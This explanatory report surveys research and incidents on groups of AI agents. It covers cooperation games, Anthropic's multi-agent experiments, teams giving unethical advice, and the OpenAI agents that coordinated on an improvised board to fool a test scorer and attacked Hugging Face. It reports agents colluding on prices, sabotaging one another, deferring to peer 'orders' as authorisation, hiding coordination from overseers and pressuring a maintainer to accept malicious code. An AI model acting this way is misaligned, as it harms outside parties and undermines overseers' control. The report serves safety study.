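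They used three games that set individual and group interests against each other. In the public goods game, each player has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among the players. If *c* of *n* players contribute, everyone receives 2*c*/*n*, and those who kept their unit still have it. Everyone ends up with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a player's own contribution returns only 2/*n* to them, so contributing leaves a player 0.5 units worse off in a group of 4 and about 0.97 worse off in a group of 64.

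In the second game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third, players harvest a shared resource such as a forest, and if everyone takes as much as possible in even one round, the resource never recovers.

Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy and others for one that served the group. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each type for each game, or 9,216 in all. The strategies could respond to earlier rounds, but players saw only how many others had cooperated and could not communicate.

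One test mixed a model's selfish and group-minded strategies in different proportions and measured the total payoff. The models differed substantially, and Gemini's two types of strategy were the least distinct across all three games, so a user's choice between them would change the agent's behaviour less than with the other models.

Another test simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and one of the two attitudes for their agent. After each set of games, users compared results with a randomly chosen peer and were more likely to copy one who had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs ended up low, even without any user wanting a bad result for the group. It helps explain this that a player in a large public goods game gets back almost none of what they contribute.

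This is stronger evidence about incentives than about products. The three models are small versions, and Willis and colleagues limited the models' reasoning to save money. The agents were fixed programs in simple games, whereas a commercial agent can use tools, send messages and change its plan. However, people can read and test a coded strategy before they use it, so developers could repeat the method cheaply with each new model.

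### Cooperation that nobody designed

A more hopeful experiment comes from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, which is separate from DeepMind. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, with each agent learning to maximise its own reward. The agents were small models that process a game's history and do not use language.

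Weis and colleagues had agents play half their games against another learning agent and half against a simple program. The program's probability of cooperating depended only on the previous round, and the team set these probabilities at random. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with one another under both training methods the team tried. When the team told the agents who their opponent was, or trained them only against other learners, they ended up defecting.

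Weis and colleagues propose that cooperation emerges from agents' attempts to exploit each other. Varied opponents force an agent to work out during the game whom it is facing and adapt. This leaves it open to extortion, because an opponent can steer it towards cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward. To check this, they froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extorters then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

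Weis and colleagues suggest that the same approach could scale up, because large language models also train on varied data and adapt to what they have just seen, but they have not shown this for language models. Training that makes agents cooperate without being told to could also do harm by making sellers' agents collude on prices. This experiment was not designed to examine that possibility.

### Who did the work, and whether anyone has tested the proposals

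| Work | Type | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Strategy that sets structural risks aside | 30 people from DeepMind, one of whom had since left |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Argument and proposal | Seven people at DeepMind |
| Patchwork AGI framework | Argument and proposal | Several of the same DeepMind researchers |
| Franklin and colleagues | Classification of attacks and research agenda | Five people at DeepMind |
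| Smith and colleagues | Experiment | A team led from the Cooperative AI Foundation, with seven DeepMind researchers among its 18 main authors |
| Willis and colleagues | Experiment | Four people at King's College London, one of them also at DeepMind |
| Weis and colleagues | Experiment | Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team |

The papers written entirely by DeepMind researchers contain arguments and proposals, while outside institutions led the experiments that had DeepMind co-authors. The newer writing also comes from a small group. All five people who wrote the agent traps paper had worked on *Virtual Agent Economies*, and Leibo's name is on four of the seven works. Nobody who wrote the April 2025 safety strategy worked on either of those two papers. DeepMind researchers also contributed to the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues.

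The experiments do not test the main proposals. To test the bond, researchers could run the same group of agents with and without it and see whether harmful behaviour falls, and whether honest agents leave because they cannot afford the deposit. A test of circuit breakers would need agents that can start a crash. Because fees and taxes change the payoffs directly, researchers could first try them in the games that Willis and colleagues used.

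The patchwork paper calls for prototypes, starting with narrow and controllable markets, and says that many of its measures still need development. Six months later, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) said that the field lacked tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the behaviour of large groups. By then the company was helping to offer up to $10 million to outside researchers, whom it asked to build realistic sandboxes and testbeds, among other things. In June 2026, DeepMind was thus still looking for the tools it would need to test its own proposals publicly, though it may have run tests that it has not published.

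## What did Anthropic find when it put groups of Claude agents together?

Anthropic has mostly run experiments, often with groups of its own commercial models, while Google DeepMind's researchers have mostly proposed safeguards for groups of agents. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published the broadest set of experiments in August 2026, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. In these tests, Claude agents fixed prices, flooded a shared system with requests and sabotaged one another's work, though newer models often did better than older ones.

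The August publication is a company post, not a peer-reviewed paper, and it leaves out some details a reviewer would ask for, such as how many times the researchers ran the pricing experiment.

Claude models come in several lines. Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet and Opus are larger, and Mythos is the most capable. Within a line, a higher number means a newer model, and Mythos Preview came before Mythos 5.

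### A joint search for security flaws

The researchers first tested whether agents find more security flaws when they work together. They gave 45 agents identical instructions to search 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on an assigned section of code.

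With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group used more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), 27 million compared with 6.5 million, but it still found more flaws per million tokens, about 10 compared with about 3.

Much of the remaining difference comes from where the agents looked. The independent agents had to concentrate on each project's core code, while the group could search anywhere and found roughly half of its flaws outside the core. If only flaws in the core count, the group's rate falls to about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The group may still have a small advantage, since its 27 million tokens include those it spent outside the core. However, 21 flaws is a small number to compare it with, and the group could choose the most promising parts of the core.

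Anderson suggests that coordination helped so little because an agent can find a flaw that lies in one piece of code by reading that piece, without help. He expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and can tell one another what type of flaw to look for.

The group found 266 flaws, and the agents working independently found 21, of which 12 were also found by the group. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because of this small overlap, but the independent agents added only nine flaws to the group's total. Agents in the group also built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this way of working will eventually outperform uncoordinated search. The experiment measured the group's capability and did not produce a coordination failure.

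### Up to 80 agents build a game

Agents that write one large program together can't ignore one another's mistakes the way agents that search for flaws can. The researchers therefore gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared store of code. To change the shared code, an agent opened a "pull request", a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

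All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were hard to understand. The researchers tried three sets of instructions, and the choice among them made little difference. In the first, they told the agents only to form teams. In the second, they listed the teams to form. In the third, they made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

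The models worked very differently, however. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files.

The researchers measured this separation with a score for code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, they calculated the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged across files, weighting each file by the proportion the agent had written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18, because the first file counts nine times as much as the second. Only Sonnet 5 combined a relatively high score with a high rate of merged changes.

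The older models' abandoned changes are a clear case of miscoordination, since every agent in a group had the same goal. The problem worsened as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, with the share of merged changes falling most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The newer models had high merge rates, so they avoided this problem, but a merged change can still be poor, and the games did not improve.

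### Copies that make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch, a separate line of work on the code. In several runs of a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, more than one called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked each member of another group to make something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects hit similar problems even though they could talk to one another.

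Anthropic attributes this to how little copies of a model differ when their instructions and surrounding software are similar. If one copy makes a bad decision, many others probably will too.

Similar behaviour is harmless when it produces two stories with the same title, but it can overwhelm a shared resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

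The flooded queue is a correlated failure because the agents chose the same harmful tactic. It also resembles overfishing, which Hammond and colleagues count as conflict. The agents failed in a similar way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which lowered their rewards.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. A forum where agents agree on rules might help, depending on their instructions and how readily the model cooperates. But a forum alone may not be enough, because the agents that chose the same kinds of program could already talk to one another.

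### Sellers that avoid a price war

The pricing experiment resembles the earlier example of two sellers, which economists call a Bertrand game, but with three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price (10 in the exchange that Anthropic quotes), and each tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

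The private agreement is unambiguous because the agents put it in writing. The price matching is harder to interpret because full price competition would also bring the sellers to the same price. Identical prices are a sign of tacit collusion only if they stay well above the cost of 10, and the post does not report how high they were.

This result doesn't depend on unusual models or malicious instructions. Anderson notes that Claude has also formed illegal cartels in a market simulation that Anthropic uses in its system cards. It would be useful to repeat the pricing game with an explicit instruction to obey competition law, since a company could easily give its own agent one.

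### Deciding whom to believe

Agents that depend on others for information need to know when to doubt them. To study this, the researchers had a Claude agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. They didn't warn the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so an honest scout would eventually contradict the liar.

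Two simple policies set the limits for comparison. One trusted every report, and the other ignored the lying scout as soon as contradictions with two other scouts revealed which one it was. Newer models came closer to the second, better policy. When the scout lied often in the routing task, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

The scouts were scripts, so the test involved only one agent and no conflict between agents. It measured how easily a dishonest source could exploit that agent, which matters in a conflict.

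The opposite problem is too little trust in someone who knows something important. Psychologists study it with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the information that everyone has favours the wrong answer. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of Ann, and each knows a different fact in favour of Bea. If the facts matter equally, each agent's own information favours Ann, but their combined information favours Bea by four facts to three. They discover this only if they share what they know and take one another seriously.

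The researchers ran 400 tasks of this kind for each model, in which groups of four agents discussed a decision about hiring, investment or buying property and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because they did not combine those facts. This is another case of miscoordination.

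Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a related result from Emory and Stanford universities. Groups of agents did worse than their most capable member, even when they knew which member was the expert. They tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and the problem grew with group size.

Making agents more sceptical in general would protect them from the lying scout but might make them ignore a colleague with a crucial fact. Anthropic points out that people solve this partly through institutions. They use reputation to judge how much to trust someone, and courts discount testimony from those with an interest in the result but protect a lone witness. However, Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can improve on both problems by getting better at judging who is right, even without such institutions.

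### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based its conflict experiment on something it had seen in real use. The researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same software in a new programming language, but assigned each copy a different one. The agents did not know about one another at first. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

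Agents based on every model soon treated the others as deliberate opponents, although nobody had told them to fight. They stopped one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised their own work to protect it. A person in the same position would probably have asked why their work kept disappearing.

The researchers sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
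- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
- Truce: the agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the dispute.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when the run ended.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or did not settle. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

The 98% figure describes how the runs ended more than what happened during them. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. On a live system, the damage from those first few minutes or hours might be hard to undo. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

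Agents may also reach a truce without consulting their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers accepted the result, giving up their users' instructions. In one of these runs, the eventual winner privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Asking a human would have kept the decision with the people responsible for it.

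### Did newer models solve the problem?

Anthropic concludes that "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level," but its results support only part of that claim.

| Experiment | Type of failure | Did newer or more capable models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flaws | None; a measure of capability | Mythos Preview's group found 266 flaws and Opus 4.8's found 41 |
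| Game building | Miscoordination | Yes, but most did so by working separately |
| Identical choices | Correlated failure | No comparison reported |
| Flooded job queue | Correlated failure and conflict | No comparison reported |
| Pricing game | Collusion | No comparison reported |
| Lying scouts | Vulnerability to deception | Yes |
| Hidden-profile decisions | Miscoordination | Yes, with a large jump for Mythos 5 |
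| Incompatible instructions | Conflict | Yes, but unevenly |

Newer models did better than older ones in every experiment on miscoordination or conflict where the post compares them. Hammond and colleagues would expect this for miscoordination, but they thought greater capability would help less with conflict, so the high rate of truces among Mythos 5 agents is encouraging.

The improvement does not closely follow general capability, though. Sonnet 5 shared code better than Mythos Preview, which belongs to a more capable line. Mythos Preview often locked out the other agents before resolving a conflict. The models also differ in their training, and Anthropic may have trained some of them to work with other agents. Anderson thinks it probably trains models to act as subagents. The experiments cannot separate the effects of such training and greater intelligence.

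The pricing game shows that the conclusion is also too general. Agents there began coordinating almost at once, without any training for it that the post describes, and the coordination was the harmful part. Agents can be poor at combining what they know but good at keeping prices high, and a company that trains them to cooperate more readily could make the pricing problem worse. Anderson describes a similar tension between agents that drop their own task too easily when a group wants something else and agents that pursue it so stubbornly that they end up in a turf war.

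### Whether individual alignment carries over to a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams built from the same model. This makes it a better test of how much individual alignment helps than the August post, which doesn't measure how well each model behaves on its own. The paper's first three authors work at Anthropic.

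Ten of the 12 tasks asked for business advice, such as how a bank could increase its profits from new loans. Shen and colleagues based them on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, so each had a profitable solution that a regulator had alleged to be illegal. A team's managers, specialists and "interns" communicated by email. The other two were software tasks. One involved a news recommender for a site where false stories attracted more views. The other involved a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

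A language model graded each business proposal from 0 to 1 on business value and, separately, on how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Shen and colleagues call the second grade an ethics score. For the software tasks, they replaced the ethics score with the share of misinformation or missed sepsis cases.

Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than single agents. In the bank example, according to Infobae, the single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending and suggested programmes to improve people's finances instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team designed a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

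A single agent that refuses a task gets a perfect ethics score, but Shen and colleagues found that refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap between single agents and teams in the business tasks. They also asked people to rate 74 proposals without telling them where the proposals came from. On average, the raters gave the teams' proposals 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

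Two features of teamwork appear to have caused the gap. A manager split the task into narrow parts, and agents working on a financial forecast or a web search did not consider whether the whole plan was fair. Some agents did raise ethical concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and left them out of later ones. In the software tasks, agents assigned to review a colleague's work tended to run the existing tests and approve it. Team size and structure made little difference across 90 variations.

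Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent.

| Task | Teams' ethics deficit, Opus 4.1 | Teams' ethics deficit, Opus 4.5 | Teams' business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Teams' business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
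| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.1, the ethics gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in two of the three settings, because teams improved while single agents' scores hardly changed. In the third setting, both recommended less misinformation, but the gap between them stayed the same. A better model can therefore make a team much safer, but developers can't count on it. Opus 4.5 may also be more capable than Opus 4.1, so better alignment might not be the only reason for the change.

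The teams' business advantage shrank along with the ethics gap, which suggests that much of the advantage had come from proposals a better-behaved agent would not make. A company that chooses between models by business results alone could prefer the less ethical team.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between teams and single agents with Claude Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble with basic steps such as sending an email in the right format. Teams may behave better than single agents in other applications.

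These failures don't exactly fit any of the three types of multi-agent failure. The agents shared a goal and achieved it, but in ways that would have harmed people outside the team, such as borrowers or patients. The closest match is miscoordination over a constraint, because some agents recognised that the plan was unethical but the team did not act on that.

### Other models, real goods and separate users

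Most of the August experiments used groups of identical Claude models on artificial tasks, and no real customer or patient was at risk. Anthropic's other research on groups of agents covers some of the conditions these experiments lacked, but no single study covers all of them.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested models from several companies in *Mind Viruses*, a study of ideas that spread because every agent that adopts them passes them on. The two lead researchers belonged to the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers, and two of their colleagues worked at Anthropic.

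In the main experiment, six agents worked on a coding project. One of them had instructions to spread an idea, and at first it could do so only by sending messages. The researchers used another language model to revise these instructions repeatedly, keeping the versions that spread the idea best. At the end, they checked each agent's memory file and counted an agent as converted only if the file clearly argued for the idea.

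Concern for the welfare of whales, a harmless idea, spread widely. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began recruiting one another for a whale conservation project. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of this spread.

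Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. If a harmful idea did spread, many agents would fail together even if they hadn't started with the same mistake. Anderson cautions that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. Researchers found the ideas used in the experiment by searching for them, and ideas that arise in a large group of working agents might be harder to recognise or block.

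Anthropic has also let agents trade real goods. In 2025, it described Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. *Project Deal* (2026) put agents on both sides of every sale. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had a $100 budget. The agents negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

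The researchers ran the market four times, but only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, all the agents used Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with Opus did, with average scores of 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices after the researchers accounted for the seller's asking price.

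This is early support for Tomašev and colleagues' concern that better agents could widen inequality. The result doesn't fit conflict, collusion or miscoordination very well, since both sides agreed to the deals and may have gained from them. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at one company in a friendly setting. Companies whose agents compete for customers would have stronger reasons to exploit a weaker agent.

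A later study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), came out of the same fellowship programme in November and looked at separate users whose agents must share something. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings based on everyday tasks, such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

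The problems varied by model and setting. Some groups stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. These are partly failures of coordination and partly conflicts between users' interests. A shared agent can settle such conflicts, but competing companies are unlikely to hand their decisions to a single agent.

Some simple changes helped. When agents shared a budget, they did better with a designated leader and clear priorities. For the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. They released three of the four settings as a benchmark called MAMUBench, so other researchers can check whether such fixes work with newer models.

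## What did OpenAI and others learn from incidents in which agents acted together?

Anthropic's researchers put their agents together on purpose. At OpenAI in July 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone found one another, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human told them to. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran later that month, agents from separate runs also coordinated unprompted. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, by contrast, a human attacker organised the agents.

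The two fullest accounts of the Hugging Face incident came out on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

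### From a request for help to an attack

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

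On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the discussion was about how to fool the test's automated scorer. The agents had already worked out the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the permitted way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had, and the days of work that followed did not help them pass.

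About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger compute budget. It took over the founder's notes and started assigning work. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that originated with this agent.

The agents targeted Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. On 11 July one agent confirmed a way in, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% took part. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and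 Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.

This was collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI wanted them to work independently. It happened in a single-principal setting, but OpenAI's control over the agents was of little use until somebody noticed. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, 11 days after the first message.

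OpenAI staff had seen agents coordinating before the attack but had not treated it as an emergency. Agents began leaving one another messages during training in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. In June, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents using a message board during another ExploitGym run, and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

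### What the group could do

The group's capabilities came close to emergent agency, and Hammond and colleagues had found no example of this among advanced AI agents. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group passed some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its work, so only other agents can learn from what happens afterwards. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped running, although one noted in its reasoning that it would never see the result.

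The board also let an agent near the end of its budget pass its notes to a successor, and it made a technique that one agent discovered available to hundreds of others.

The agents soon developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources and posted "hold" and "veto" messages to stop one another from acting. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Nobody wrote to the first mailbox, but the second got replies and other agents copied the idea. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them.

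These rules often failed. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered. The group was looking for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The evidence that the group had goals of its own is weaker. Some agents abandoned their tasks to gather access and information for everyone, but the group's goal was still close to each member's original goal of passing the test. Anderson expects such groups to become more ambitious than the agents that form them, because an agent with a large goal needs more help and has more reason to recruit. He concedes that the evidence from this group is mixed, since it stuck to an unambitious goal.

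### Information, example and orders

One agent can influence another by telling it something useful, setting an example or giving it orders. These are worth separating because a safeguard against one may do nothing to stop the others.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to tag the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at around the busiest time. The tags recorded each agent's stated reasons for joining, and an agent could have more than one.

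| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or the agents were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or return a favour | 21 |

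Most agents wrote about what they hoped to find, and far fewer wrote about what others had asked of them. The timing also fits this, since the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% in the hours after one of them confirmed a working method. But the suggestion that Hugging Face might hold something useful had itself spread through the board, so an agent could be influenced by its peers without mentioning them.

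The example of other agents influenced at least some of them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised the problem but that ethical doubts rarely limited what they did.

An order from one agent could override another's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first then went ahead. In its reasoning, it called the message an authorisation, although no human had given one.

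Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could end their runs. One of these agents wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Several of them believed that the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen an improperly obtained answer, so they thought they had little to lose. That may help explain what looks like extreme deference.

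Agents sometimes restrained one another. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access. Another vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent complied. A few agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and stayed out of it. None alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so.

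Anderson cautions that the strength of peer influence is still unclear. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, and those agents may have been easier to persuade. The figure of over 90% covers only the agents that had found the board and used it for hours, out of tens of thousands in the test. Nearly all the attackers were also copies of one model in much the same predicament. Given the same information, many might have made the same choice without peer pressure, as copies of Claude did in Anthropic's laboratory. The incident would then be partly a correlated failure.

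To help separate these explanations, researchers could give agents the same facts in an ordinary document, in a message from agents already acting on them, or in an order from another agent. If the document led to as many attacks as the message or the order, peers would matter mainly as a source of information. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the research model because they had no access to it. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and had also restricted its own researchers' access.

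### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They therefore had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they could not rule that out. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, because copies of the same model may fail together, and that advice applies to investigations too.

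The investigators had some independence. They took no payment but accepted free computing worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the table of motives. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages and could link well over 95% of the relevant activity to agents in their transcripts. The table of motives depends on one AI model's interpretation of what other models wrote, and the researchers did not have time to check it carefully.

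### Did subagent training teach this behaviour?

OpenAI trains its frontier models to start a few subagents, divide a task among them and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of this training. In its view, models learned that working with other agents is useful when they have the tool, and then looked for ways to do it without the tool.

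After the incident, OpenAI searched records of past training and found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised. One agent would leave a note, often as a memory aid for itself, and another would find it and infer that other agents were present. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

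This is decent evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, but weaker evidence that subagent training started it. The research model was also in training while the earlier message board was running, so it may have learned from direct practice. A third possibility is that a capable agent that gets stuck on a task and finds traces of other agents will work out for itself that they might help. All three explanations could be partly true, and OpenAI's account combines the first two. A cleaner test would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them as an orchestrator and subagent, and count how often each improvises a communication channel.

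It is even less certain whether the same training made agents obey one another. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in causing agents to defer to others. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI links that training to communication between agents, but it lists "agents adopting goals from one another" as a separate problem and does not give it the same cause. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The suggestion is plausible because a subagent's job is to accept tasks from another agent, but it remains a hypothesis.

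Anderson would be less concerned about the incident if subagent training explained most of it than if agents had learned, from being rewarded for results, that recruiting others is a generally useful strategy. A developer can change how it trains subagents, but agents could relearn the general strategy under any training that rewards success on hard tasks.

### Coordination across separate UK tests

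AISI, which evaluates frontier models for the British government, disclosed in its August 2026 *Incident Report* that agents in a routine cybersecurity test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The accompanying technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and describes the attempts as unsuccessful.

The test consisted of 122 runs with seven models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI identified 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, 17 of them in runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent pressed the volunteer in charge of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

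The multi-agent part of the incident has received less attention. Anderson reports that Mythos 5 agents coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. OpenAI's models are therefore not the only ones to coordinate unprompted. However, the 19 actions include everything outside the scope of the test, so they don't show how often agents coordinated. Anderson also considers the case less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

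Subagent training could still help explain that attack. Anderson would like Anthropic to confirm whether it trains its models as subagents too. If models without such training also coordinated across runs, the training would look like a less important cause.

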